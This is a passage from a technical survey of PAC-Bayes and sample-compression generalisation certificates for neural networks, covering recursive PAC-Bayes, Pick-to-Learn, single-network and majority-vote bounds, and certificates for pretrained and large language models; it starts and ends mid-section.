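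$$B_2 = 0.136 + \tfrac12 \times 0.370 = 0.321.$$

The ordinary split bound also applies to this posterior, because $Q_1$ does not depend on the second chunk. The empirical error of $Q_2$ was 0.143 on the whole training set. If it was about the same on the second chunk, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with the same KL term gives roughly 0.24, including an allowance for the random draws of the weights. In this example, also using the first 30,000 images to certify made the certificate worse.

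### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Wu and colleagues compared their method with a data-free prior and with two versions of a half-and-half split. One version bounds the plain loss, and the other bounds the excess loss over a reference predictor. For the recursion, they gave later steps more data and reserved half of the total for the last step. With eight steps, the chunks grow from 469 to 30,000 images. The table gives their 2024 averages over five runs, at 96.5% confidence.

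| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST certificate | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Single split | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Single split, excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 steps | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 steps | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
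| Recursive, 6 steps | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.255 |
| Recursive, 8 steps | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

More steps lowered both the test error and the certificate on both data sets, and with six or more steps the recursion beat every alternative in the table. In the eight-step MNIST run, the KL term per image fell from 0.031 in the second step to 0.0006 in the last, because each prior needed little change to fit the next chunk.

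However, the single-split rows come from a weak version of the method. In 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got a certificate of 0.0279 on MNIST from a single split, using a similar network with two hidden layers instead of three. They trained their prior as an ordinary network, whereas Wu and colleagues trained theirs by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, which kept it close to its random starting weights and left it inaccurate.

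The data-free baseline also seems to have been poorly optimised. The first step of the two-step run alone gave a certificate of 0.370 after training on only half of the images. The baseline minimised the same kind of bound on all of them but gave a worse certificate, 0.457.

The eight-step posterior can also be certified directly, with the seventh distribution as its prior and the last 30,000 images as the certificate set. With the published KL term and an error of 0.101, the ordinary bound is about 0.12, below the recursive bound of 0.158. The improvement over the single split therefore came from training in stages, which produced better priors, and reusing the early data did not tighten the certificate.

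The formula suggests why. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the certificate after eight steps is

$$B_8 = E_8 + \tfrac12 E_7 + \tfrac14 E_6 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{64}E_2 + \tfrac{1}{128}B_1.$$

The first chunk counts only towards $B_1$, which has a weight of less than 1%. The last three excess terms make up more than four fifths of the total. More steps would not have helped much, because the bounds on the excess had levelled off at about 0.074, and iterating $B = 0.074 + B/2$ converges to 0.148.

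Unlike a split, a recursive certificate covers the whole of training, from the data-free prior onwards. This only partly answers the objection that a bound with a learned prior leaves out the learning of the prior, because the weights heavily discount the early steps, where the KL terms are largest.

*Recursive PAC-Bayes* left the choice of $\gamma$ and the data split to later work. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) restates the theorem for general losses, allowing any suitable PAC-Bayes bound on the excess, and applies it to reinforcement learning agents.

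### Pick-to-Learn

Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, dropped the prior altogether. Their method trains a network on as few examples as possible and certifies it by how few it needed. For two-class problems it works as follows:

1. Start with an initial network and an empty list of picked examples.
2. Among the examples not yet picked, find the one with the highest cross-entropy loss.
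3. If the network classifies that example correctly, stop.
4. Otherwise add it to the list, train a network on the list, and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the network is correct on every example it did not train on. The algorithm used all of these examples to choose which ones to train on, so they are not an independent test set. The guarantee comes instead from *sample compression* theory, which covers predictors that can be rebuilt from a small part of the data.

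If unpicked examples were removed, the algorithm would still pick the same examples and reach the same result. Adding a new example that the final network gets wrong would change the picks, because the algorithm would not have stopped. The risk is therefore at most the probability that one more example changes the picks. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) develops the theory that bounds this probability.

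The certificate depends only on the number of examples $n$, the number of picks $k$ and $\delta$. Paccagnan and colleagues define it by an equation with two long sums. To a close approximation, it is the value $\varepsilon$ above $k/n$ that solves

$$\binom nk \varepsilon^k(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k} = \frac{\delta}{2n\varepsilon}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of exactly $k$ errors in $n$ trials with error rate $\varepsilon$, so each pick counts much like an error on a test set of size $n$. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.035$, 50 picks give a certificate of about 0.076 and 100 picks give about 0.135. For comparison, the binomial tail bound for 50 errors on a separate test set of 1,000 examples is 0.064.

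When the labels are random, the network can only guess on examples it has not trained on, so the algorithm keeps picking until hardly any are left, and the certificate is rightly uninformative. Unlike a PAC-Bayes certificate, the guarantee applies to a single ordinary network, and its size does not depend on the number of weights. However, the algorithm must train the network repeatedly, with 100 picks requiring 100 rounds of training.

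Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with test-set bounds and with PAC-Bayes bounds that use a learned prior, training a network with three hidden layers of 600 units on the two-class version of MNIST. They divided the 60,000 training images into 60 sets of 1,000 and trained on one set at a time. For the other two methods, they varied the share of data used for training or for the prior. Pick-to-Learn gave comparable or better certificates, and its networks had lower test errors. Sets of 1,000 images favour Pick-to-Learn because it holds out no data, and holding out data hurts most when samples are small. The result therefore does not show that Pick-to-Learn would also do better with all 60,000 images.

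Later work extended the method to new settings. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) derives bounds of this kind for real-valued losses, which the original theorem does not cover. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) applies Pick-to-Learn to networks that learn a series of tasks, and notes that no compression scheme for deep networks existed until recently. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) calls Pick-to-Learn "very effective at deriving tight deep learning bounds", and points out that *coresets*, small subsets chosen to represent a full training set, fit the same theory and could be certified in the same way.

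## Can the bound be sharpened, or made to cover a single network?

A sharper bound would gain little once the prior is learned from data. A single network drawn at random from the posterior can get a guarantee about as tight as the randomised predictor's. The standard bound for a majority vote is twice the randomised predictor's, and no comparably general guarantee is known for the deep network at the posterior mean.

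### Sharper formulas for training

Closed-form versions of the bound matter only in training, since the final certificate uses the exact inverse. In October 2025 García-Pérez and colleagues derived two that are tighter than the quadratic bound. As before, $q$ is the empirical risk, $p$ the risk and $c$ the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. The first formula adds a factor of $1-q$ to the refined form of Pinsker's inequality:

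$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge \frac{(p-q)^2}{2p(1-q)}, \quad\text{so}\quad p \le \left(\sqrt{q+\tfrac{c(1-q)}{2}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{c(1-q)}{2}}\right)^2.$$

The second starts from $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge p - \sqrt{2pq-q^2}$, which gives

$$p \le q + c + \sqrt{2qc}.$$

With zero empirical risk, this equals $c$, which is half the value of the quadratic bound. The second formula is the tightest known when $q$ and $c$ are both small, and the first is the tightest known when $q$ is large and $c$ is small. For larger $c$, the old square-root bound is still the best closed-form bound.

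They also showed how to do without a formula. The certificate $p$ solves $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = c$, so when training changes $q$ and $c$ slightly, $p$ has to change by just enough to keep the two sides equal. Differentiating both sides gives the exact gradient:

$$\nabla p = \frac{\left(\log\frac{p}{q}+\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)\nabla q + \nabla c}{\frac{1-q}{1-p}-\frac{q}{p}}.$$

Pascal Germain and colleagues had used a special case of this for linear classifiers in 2009, but later work on neural networks overlooked it.

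The table gives the 2025 error certificates, all of which use data-free priors. "Corrected" means that training rescales the gradient of the surrogate loss to match the error rate. "Tuned" means that training also adjusts the weight of the KL term. The CIFAR-10 networks have about 10,000 and 12,000 weights and were trained with the correction.

| Objective | MNIST | MNIST, corrected | MNIST, corrected and tuned | CIFAR-10, 4 layers | CIFAR-10, 5 layers |
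|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.425 | 0.345 | 0.315 | 0.841 | above 0.9 |
| Second new formula | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.315 | 0.745 | above 0.9 |
| Exact gradient | 0.356 | 0.325 | 0.315 | 0.738 | 0.756 |

Both new objectives clearly beat the quadratic one before tuning, but tuning removes the difference. The exact gradient's lead over the new formula is within the variation between runs, except on the five-layer network, where only the exact gradient moved the posterior away from the prior.

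In the first column, the new formula does better than the exact gradient. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the formula giving the KL term too little weight, which happens to help the error rate. Their own formulas do not support this explanation. At the solution reported for the exact gradient, the new formula gives $c$ a weight of 1.04 relative to $q$, while the exact bound gives it 0.86. Another possible explanation is that the search over prior widths picked different widths for the two objectives.

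### What would carry over to learned priors

García-Pérez and colleagues did not test learned priors, but the effect of the formulas is easy to work out. In the earlier invented example, with an empirical risk of 0.02 and a KL term of 30, both new formulas give 0.0286, barely below the quadratic bound's 0.0287. The second gives the KL term a relative weight of 3.2, between the quadratic bound's 3.3 and the exact bound's 2.9. Exact gradients take almost no extra computation, so there is no reason not to use them, but they would change the result very little.

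Correcting for the surrogate loss is less certain to help. The correction reduces the weight of the KL term, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the objective that gave the KL term the most weight produced the tightest certificates. In their best MNIST result, the KL term was already negligible, so a better objective could have helped only by lowering the empirical error.

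### A certificate for one drawn network

The kernel theorem that Rivasplata and colleagues proved in 2020 has a part about single networks. The averaged version applies Markov's inequality after averaging over the weights. Applying it before averaging gives a statement about one draw $w$ from the posterior $Q_S$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw together,

$$f(S,w) \le \log\frac{dQ_S}{dQ^0_S}(w) + \log\frac{\xi}{\delta}.$$

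Take $f = n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L_S(w)\|L(w))$ and a prior learned on separate data, so that $S$ is now the certificate set and $n$ its size. Then $\xi$ is at most $2\sqrt n$, and

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(w)\,\|\,L(w)\big) \le \frac1n\left[\log\frac{dQ_S}{dQ^0}(w)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right].$$

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with the KL term replaced by a log density ratio, which compares how likely the posterior and the prior are to produce this particular network. Bounds of this kind are called *disintegrated* or pointwise. Olivier Catoni published an earlier version in 2007, as did Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret.

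The KL term is the average of the log ratio over the posterior. For Gaussians with the same variance in every direction, the log ratio is also Gaussian, with mean equal to the KL term and variance twice that. If the KL term is 30, most draws have a log ratio between 22 and 38. When the KL term is very small, the log ratio is often negative, which makes the certificate slightly tighter than a KL term of zero would.

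Computing the certificate also takes only one pass over the certificate images instead of 150,000, and requires no allowance for estimating an average over random weights. This removes two practical disadvantages compared with a test-set bound, although the extra $\log(2\sqrt n)$ remains.

The failure probability $\delta$ covers an unlucky draw of the network as well as unlucky data, so a user who draws ten networks and keeps the one with the lowest certificate has to add $\log 10$ to the numerator. The theorem also covers only one training procedure, fixed in advance. The procedure may search over settings, as long as it chooses a posterior before drawing the network. If it instead drew and compared a network for each of the 1,260 combinations of settings in the grid of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the union bound would have to include all 1,260.

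### Replacing the log ratio in training

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* that nobody had used disintegrated bounds in practice. They found the log ratio hard to minimise. If a training step draws the weights $\mu+\varepsilon$, the gradient of the log ratio with respect to $\mu$ contains the term $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$. This term is pure noise with a standard deviation of $1/\sigma$ for every weight, so the noise grows as the posterior narrows.

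Their alternative uses the Rényi divergence, which depends on the two distributions as a whole and not on the draw. For an order $\alpha > 1$ it is

$$D_\alpha(Q\|Q^0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q^0}\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dQ^0}(w)\right)^\alpha\right],$$

and it approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw,

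$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(w)\,\|\,L(w)\big) \le \frac1n\left[D_\alpha(Q_S\|Q^0)+\frac{2\alpha-1}{\alpha-1}\log\frac2\delta+\log(2\sqrt n)\right].$$

Viallard and colleagues chose $\alpha = 2$ and estimated that, with 5,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, covering a single network adds about 0.002 to the right-hand side. That figure includes only the extra logarithms. For Gaussians with equal variances, the KL term is also twice as large as in the ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl bound, because $D_\alpha$ is $\alpha$ times the KL divergence.

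The next table compares the three certificates for an empirical error of 0.02, 30,000 certificate examples and 96.5% overall confidence. The averaged certificate includes the allowance for 150,000 weight draws. The log-ratio column assumes a draw whose log ratio equals the KL term.

| KL term | Averaged | One network, log ratio | One network, Rényi with $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0252 | 0.0239 | 0.0255 |
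| 30 | 0.0295 | 0.0280 | 0.0318 |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.117 |

With the small KL terms that learned priors give, all three are close. The Rényi certificate is looser when the KL term is large, mostly because of the choice of the order $\alpha$. The best order for these Gaussians is $1+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/\mathrm{KL}}$. For a KL term of 1,000 that is about 1.06, which lowers the certificate from 0.117 to 0.085. The user has to fix the order in advance or take a union bound over a short list of orders.

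### Experiments with learned priors

In their 2021 experiments, Viallard and colleagues split the training data of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in half. They trained the prior's centre on one half and saved the weights after each of $T$ passes, giving $T$ candidate priors. They picked the candidate with the lowest error on the *certificate* half, which adds $\log T$ to the numerator. Finally, they trained the posterior on the certificate half by minimising one of four disintegrated bounds, keeping the variance fixed, and averaged the results over 400 drawn networks.

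The Rényi bound gave the tightest certificate in 20 of 24 settings, and its advantage grew as the noise became smaller. With a variance of $10^{-5}$ and the larger of two learning rates, its certificates were 0.011 on MNIST and 0.302 on CIFAR-10. Minimising the log-ratio bound gave 0.254 and 0.688, because the noisy gradient pushed the weights far from the prior, to a log ratio of about 7,600 on MNIST. This looseness comes from the training rather than the inequality, so someone could train with the Rényi or the KL objective and then certify the drawn network with the log-ratio bound, which would usually give the tightest certificate.

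The Rényi certificates were also tighter than the averaged certificates for the same posteriors, which were 0.033 and 0.368 in the same setting. This comparison favors the single network because the averaged certificates used only 400 weight draws. At $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance for so few draws raises an observed error from 0.010 to 0.032, compared with 0.011 for 150,000 draws.

Others have since extended the approach to other guarantees. Viallard, Emonet and colleagues derived disintegrated bounds that accept any measure of a model's complexity (*Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, 2024). Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues derived bounds for risks other than the plain average, including those sensitive to subgroups on which a model does badly (*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*).

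### The posterior mean and the majority vote

Many users would rather deploy the network at the posterior mean, or an ensemble of networks that vote, than rely on one random draw. These predictors are often more accurate. On MNIST with a data-free prior, the best randomised predictor of García-Pérez and colleagues had a test error of 0.163, compared with 0.096 for the network at its mean and 0.093 for an ensemble.

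The majority vote can only be wrong on an example if networks with at least half of the posterior's probability are wrong on it, so by Markov's inequality its risk is at most $2L(Q)$. Doubling the certificate of the randomised predictor therefore gives a certificate for the vote. The best certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues become 0.031 on MNIST and 0.333 on CIFAR-10. For the ensemble with an error of 0.093, the doubled certificate is 0.67. The vote gets a weaker guarantee than the randomised predictor even though it predicts better, because the argument doesn't account for networks cancelling out each other's mistakes.

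A second-order bound accounts for this by limiting the vote's risk to four times the probability that two independently drawn networks are both wrong on the same example. If each network had a risk of 0.1, the bound would be 0.04 if their errors were independent and 0.4 if they always failed together, compared with 0.2 from the factor of two. In two-class problems, the second-order bound is tighter than the factor of two only if two drawn networks disagree more often than a single network is wrong. A posterior that stays close to a narrow learned prior probably does not meet this condition, since its networks are nearly identical.

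The disintegrated theorem can also certify a small ensemble, since it applies to a group of drawn networks treated as one predictor. The log ratios of the members add up, so for a vote of ten networks their sum is about ten times the KL term. With a KL term of 1 and the other figures from the table above, a vote with an empirical error of 0.02 gets a certificate of 0.0254, about half of what doubling gives.

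It is harder to bound the error of the single network at the posterior mean. For a linear classifier with Gaussian noise, the classifier at the mean makes the same predictions as the majority vote, so its error is also at most twice the average error under the posterior. Deep networks lack the symmetry that makes these predictions match. The disintegrated bound does not cover the mean either, because it applies to a network drawn at random from the posterior. According to Viallard and colleagues, existing guarantees for deterministic networks rely on special architectures or on showing that noise in the weights barely changes the output.

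Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, wrote down what such a guarantee would need. For any fixed network $w$, let $a$ be the average error of the posterior's networks on the examples that $w$ gets right, and $b$ their average error on those it gets wrong. Then $L(Q) = b\,L(w) + a\,(1-L(w))$, and so

$$L(w) = \frac{L(Q)-a}{b-a}.$$

The factor of two is the worst case for a vote, with $a = 0$ and $b = \tfrac12$. For a narrow posterior, $b$ should be close to 1 at the mean network, because nearby networks fail on nearly the same examples, and the guarantee would then hardly grow. But it is difficult to prove a lower limit on $b$. Leblanc and Germain can estimate $b$ from data only if $w$ was chosen before those data were seen, and such a network could already be given an ordinary test-set bound.

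For a weighted vote among a fixed list of classifiers, the weights alone give a lower limit on $b$. With three equal voters, the vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, so $b$ is at least 2/3 and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. If one voter has nearly all the weight, the factor is close to 1. Adjusting the weights after training to exploit this gave a certificate of 0.232 on Adult, compared with 0.469 from the factor of two, at about the same test error. On cod-RNA, a set of genetic sequences, the certificate fell from 0.402 to 0.247, but the test error doubled from 0.120 to 0.236.

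Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues avoided the factor in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (September 2026) by drawing the voting weights at random, once, and certifying the resulting vote with a disintegrated bound. For problems with several classes, they trained a random forest and a prior on each half of the data and certified on the other half. The published certificate bounds the average risk of the two resulting votes. A user who deploys only one of them needs that vote's separate bound, which is computed on half of the data.

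Their certificates were far tighter than those from the factor of two or the second-order bound, and only slightly looser than certificates for votes that redraw the weights at every prediction. The log-ratio version was always tighter than the Rényi version, the opposite of the 2021 result for neural networks. The noise in the log ratio probably does less harm here because a vote has far fewer parameters than a network, but it still slowed training on three of the data sets.

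## Do the guarantees stay informative for larger and pretrained models?

So far, certificates for networks with billions of weights have been informative only when training on the certificate data changes few parameters, or when the network compresses well relative to the amount of data. For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, there is a certificate of 0.409, but it is in effect a validation-set bound. Most bounds for large language models limit the error in predicting the next piece of text, which is a poor measure of whether a model's answers are right.

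### Pretrained models as priors

A pretrained model is a network already trained on a large general data set, which users adapt to their own task by further training, called fine-tuning. Its weights can be the centre of a prior, just as weights trained on a prior set can. The proof for a split sample only needs the certificate examples to be independent of whatever produced the prior. Separately gathered pretraining data meet this condition, so all $n$ task examples can be certificate examples. The distance that fine-tuning moves the weights adds to the KL term, but pretraining adds nothing, however long it took.

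*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that predict share returns. A single fixed network has an infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior such as a Gaussian, so the bound needs either noise on the weights or a discrete set of networks. The paper also notes that the largest KL term that keeps the bound informative grows in proportion to the number of local examples, and uses this to explain why fine-tuning on a short price history barely improves forecasts. That explanation goes too far, because the bound limits only how much improvement a user can certify, and fine-tuning may achieve more.

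An unadapted model doesn't need a PAC-Bayes bound, since all $n$ examples can serve as its test set. Suppose its error on the task examples is 0.20 and fine-tuning lowers this to 0.10. The table shows how large the KL term can be before the fine-tuned model's PAC-Bayes bound is worse than the unadapted model's test-set bound. The calculation uses $\delta = 0.05$ and makes no allowance for sampling the weights.

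| Task examples | Chernoff bound, unadapted model | Largest useful KL term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.309 | about 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.232 | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.210 | about 420 |

A KL term of 50 is very small for a network with billions of weights if fine-tuning can change all of them. Methods for certifying large pretrained models therefore restrict what fine-tuning can change.

### Overlap and changes in distribution

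If the pretraining data include some of the certificate examples, the prior is no longer independent of them. A model that has memorised a share $s$ of the certificate set makes no errors on those examples, which lowers its empirical risk by about $s$ times its true error rate. With a true error of 0.20 and an overlap of 30%, the empirical error would be about 0.14. Removing the shared examples from the certificate set solves the problem, but the user must be able to identify them, and many developers do not disclose their pretraining data.

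Pretraining on the images or texts used to compute the certificate also narrows the guarantee, even if pretraining didn't use their labels. The proof still works with those inputs held fixed, but it then bounds the error for fresh labels on the same inputs, not for new inputs.

The dependence can also be indirect, as when someone picks the best of 100 pretrained models by their scores on the certificate data. They then have to add $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the bound's numerator, which raises the right-hand side by 0.046 with 100 examples and by less than 0.001 with 10,000.

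The certificate remains valid when the pretraining data differ from the task, but the pretrained weights are then a worse starting point and fine-tuning has to change them more. A difference between the certificate data and the cases the model is later used on is more serious, because the bound assumes that both come from the same distribution. If 10% of later cases are of a kind absent from the certificate data, a certificate of 0.05 only guarantees an error below $0.9\times0.05+0.1 = 0.145$.

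### Learning a few numbers

Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, kept the number of learned parameters small by combining existing networks. Given $k$ networks of the same architecture with weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$, merging produces a new one,

$$w = \alpha_1 w_1 + \dots + \alpha_k w_k,$$

and training adjusts only the coefficients $\alpha$. The prior is a Gaussian over the coefficients, centred on $1/k$ for each, so the KL term doesn't depend on the size of the networks. The networks being merged must not have been trained on the certificate examples.

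Kim and colleagues reported non-vacuous certificates from as few as 100 examples, with models including the image model CLIP ViT-B/32 and the language model Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion weights. Some existing merging methods gave non-vacuous certificates without any changes. Methods with separate coefficients for each layer have more coefficients to learn, and often gave non-vacuous certificates only when training minimised the bound itself. For one of these methods, combining a prior learned from part of the task data with training on the bound gave a good balance between test error and certificate.

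Certificates from 100 examples are still loose. In the form of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound that Kim and colleagues used, an empirical error of 0.10 gives a certificate of 0.26 at $\delta = 0.05$ even if the KL term is zero, and 0.31 if the KL term is 5.

Choosing a prompt, the instruction text given to a language model, is another way to adapt the model without changing its weights. The set of possible prompts is finite but so large that, under a uniform prior, a prompt of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a KL term of about 216. This is too large for a useful bound with a few hundred examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors. These may depend on data as long as the bound accounts for the dependence, for example by keeping those data out of the certificate set.

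### Priors that favour compressible networks

The main alternative to a learned prior gives more probability to networks with short descriptions. If a network has a description of $l$ bits, this prior gives it a KL term of at most

$$l\log 2 + 2\log l.$$

The prior is discrete, so the certificate can apply to a single network without added noise. Each kilobyte of the network's description adds about 5,700 to the KL term.

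*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used this approach to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds on problems of practical size. Its ImageNet certificate was 0.965 for a network compressed to 358 kilobytes, and the paper called its bounds "far from tight". It estimated that a network with a training error of 0.10 and a test error of 0.30 would get a sharp bound if compressed to 30 kilobytes. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives a certificate of about 0.32 in that case, which is consistent with this estimate.

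Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further in 2022, using the random subspaces described earlier. They trained a few thousand coordinates, rounded them to a small number of learned values, and encoded the result using fewer bits for common values. The starting point can be random weights, a model pretrained on other images, or a model trained on part of the task data. Only the difference from the starting point counts towards the description length.

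The table gives their certificates for the error rate at 95% confidence. The last three transfer results used pretrained versions of EfficientNet-B0, which has about 5 million weights. Most of the networks trained from random weights were smaller.

| Data set | Training images | Random start | Pretrained start (source) | Learned prior (share of data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.116 | 0.090 (SVHN) | 0.014 (50%) |
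| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 0.328 | 0.282 (CIFAR-10) | 0.101 (80%) |
| SVHN | 73,000 | 0.361 | 0.291 (ImageNet) | 0.087 (50%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.582 | 0.351 (ImageNet) | 0.166 (80%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 0.946 | 0.813 (ImageNet) | 0.444 (80%) |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.935 | – | 0.409 (50%) |

(The paper's text gives the ImageNet certificate for a random start as 0.941. It does not list test errors next to the certificates.)

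Pretraining tightened the certificate in every available comparison, even though the source images came from a different distribution. For CIFAR-10, the description shrank only from 1.2 to 1.0 kilobytes, but the certificates imply that the compressed network's training error fell from about 0.32 to about 0.14. Pretraining therefore helped mostly by allowing a lower training error with about a kilobyte of changes. Part of that improvement may come from the different architecture. Lotfi and colleagues did not report how many CIFAR images also occur in ImageNet, and the guarantee depends on there being none.

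On ImageNet itself, the compressed network was 46 kilobytes, not far from the 30 kilobytes hoped for in the 2018 paper. But its certificate implies that it misclassified about three quarters of the training images.

In every row of the last column, the best subspace had dimension zero, so the posterior was the prior. The ImageNet certificate therefore bounds the error of a network trained on half of the images and tested on the other half. With 640,000 test images, the bound is only about half a percentage point above the test error. Such a certificate can be informative at any network size.

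*Position* (2025), a critique of several generalisation measures, found that the KL term in the compression bounds barely changes as the training set grows. It argues that a bound that allows a high training error to get a short description measures the quality of the compression more than any property of the original network.

### Certificates for text classifiers

When a language model classifies text, the certificate can apply directly to its answers. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, on two yes-or-no tasks. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in CoLA, it decides whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They allowed only 30,000 coordinates to change and used the compressed size of the change as the KL term.

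| Task | Training examples | Certificate, pretrained start | Certificate, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 364,000 | 0.353 | 0.717 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 0.389 | 0.534 |

Lotfi and colleagues compared these figures with random guessing, which has an error of 0.5. A stricter baseline is a model that always gives the more common answer. About 63% of the QQP pairs are not duplicates and about 70% of the CoLA sentences are acceptable, so its error is about 0.37 on QQP and 0.30 on CoLA. The QQP certificate is only slightly better than this baseline, and the CoLA certificate is worse. The experiment still shows that pretraining tightens the bound, provided that the pretraining text did not contain the task examples.

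Later certificates for text are tighter. *Bound to Disagree* certifies a large network through a smaller surrogate that imitates it. The large network can be wrong only when the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so adding a bound on the surrogate's error to a bound on the disagreement gives a bound on the large network's error. On Amazon polarity, which contains several million product reviews labelled positive or negative, compression bounds on the surrogates' error were 0.144 for DistilBERT and 0.251 for GPT-2. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. The large network's bound is higher than the surrogate's because it also includes the disagreement.

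The same paper tested surrogates on images, with priors learned from 20% of the data. The loss was a smoothed cross-entropy, which can exceed 1. On MNIST, the surrogate had a test loss of 0.029 and a certificate of 0.124, while the target network had a test loss of 0.015 and a bound of 0.259. On CIFAR-10, the target had a test loss of 0.225 and a bound of 1.420. The surrogates' KL terms were below 2, so the posteriors had again hardly moved from the priors.

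### Bounds on next-token prediction

Language models learn by predicting each token from the text before it. Their usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, measured in bits or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This loss has no upper limit, so Lotfi and colleagues mixed the model's prediction with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, every token then has probability at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss is at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits.

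Tokens in a document depend on each other, which violates the assumption of independent examples. In 2023 Lotfi and colleagues therefore treated each document as one example and bounded the average loss per token in a new document. Their prior was data-free and centred on random weights. For GPT-2 the certificate was 0.964 for the next-token error and 12.1 bits per token for the logarithmic loss, compared with 15.6 bits for uniform guessing. Certificates for models with up to 849 million weights were almost the same. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language-model pretraining, but they required compression that made the model much worse. The compressed GPT-2 had a validation loss of 10.5 bits, compared with 4.4 for an ordinary GPT-2, and generated mostly ungrammatical text.

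Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. They used Azuma's inequality, which allows each term in a sum to depend on the earlier ones. For a loss with range $\Delta$, $m$ tokens and a prior probability $P(w)$ for the compressed network, the certificate is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat\ell_i + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(w)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2m}},$$

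where $\hat\ell_i$ is the observed loss on token $i$. There are far more tokens than documents, so mild compression is enough. Lotfi and colleagues could take published models and merely store each weight with fewer bits.

| Model | Tokens in the certificate data | Next-token error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 9 billion | 0.748 | 7.61 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.475 | 4.28 |
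| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.479 | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.583 | 6.39 |

Larger models got worse certificates because their descriptions are longer. At two bits per weight, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.06 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.20 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Subtracting this term from each certificate leaves observed errors of roughly 0.41 and 0.38, so the larger model predicted better but had a looser certificate.

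The prior in these bounds depends only on the network's compressed size, so overlap with the training data does not invalidate the bounds. They are therefore valid for LLaMA2, even though its developers did not disclose its training data.

However, the bounds cover less than an ordinary certificate. They limit the average loss over new draws of each next token, with the preceding text kept as it was in the data, so they give no guarantee for new contexts such as those in an ordinary test set. Lotfi and colleagues argued that this average loss is still relevant. Across several sizes of GPT-2, an approximation of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

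Even a tight bound on next-token loss would be weak evidence that a model's answers are good. Meta fine-tuned versions of LLaMA2 for conversation to improve their answers, but these versions had looser next-token bounds than the originals. A wrong answer can also consist almost entirely of likely tokens.

Keeping the context fixed is more natural in antibody design, where biologists start from a known protein sequence and propose changes to it. For a model of antibody sequences with 94 million weights, Lotfi and colleagues certified a next-token error of at most 0.194, compared with 0.966 for guessing. For a model four times as large, the certified bound was 0.316.

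### Why larger language models may have tighter bounds

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes the observed variation of the loss into account. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, at points in training where the number of tokens was about 20 times the number of weights. This ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Their bound limits the logarithmic loss per token, again for contexts from the training data. If $R$ is the training loss in nats, the certificate for a smoothed model stored with $b$ bits per weight is

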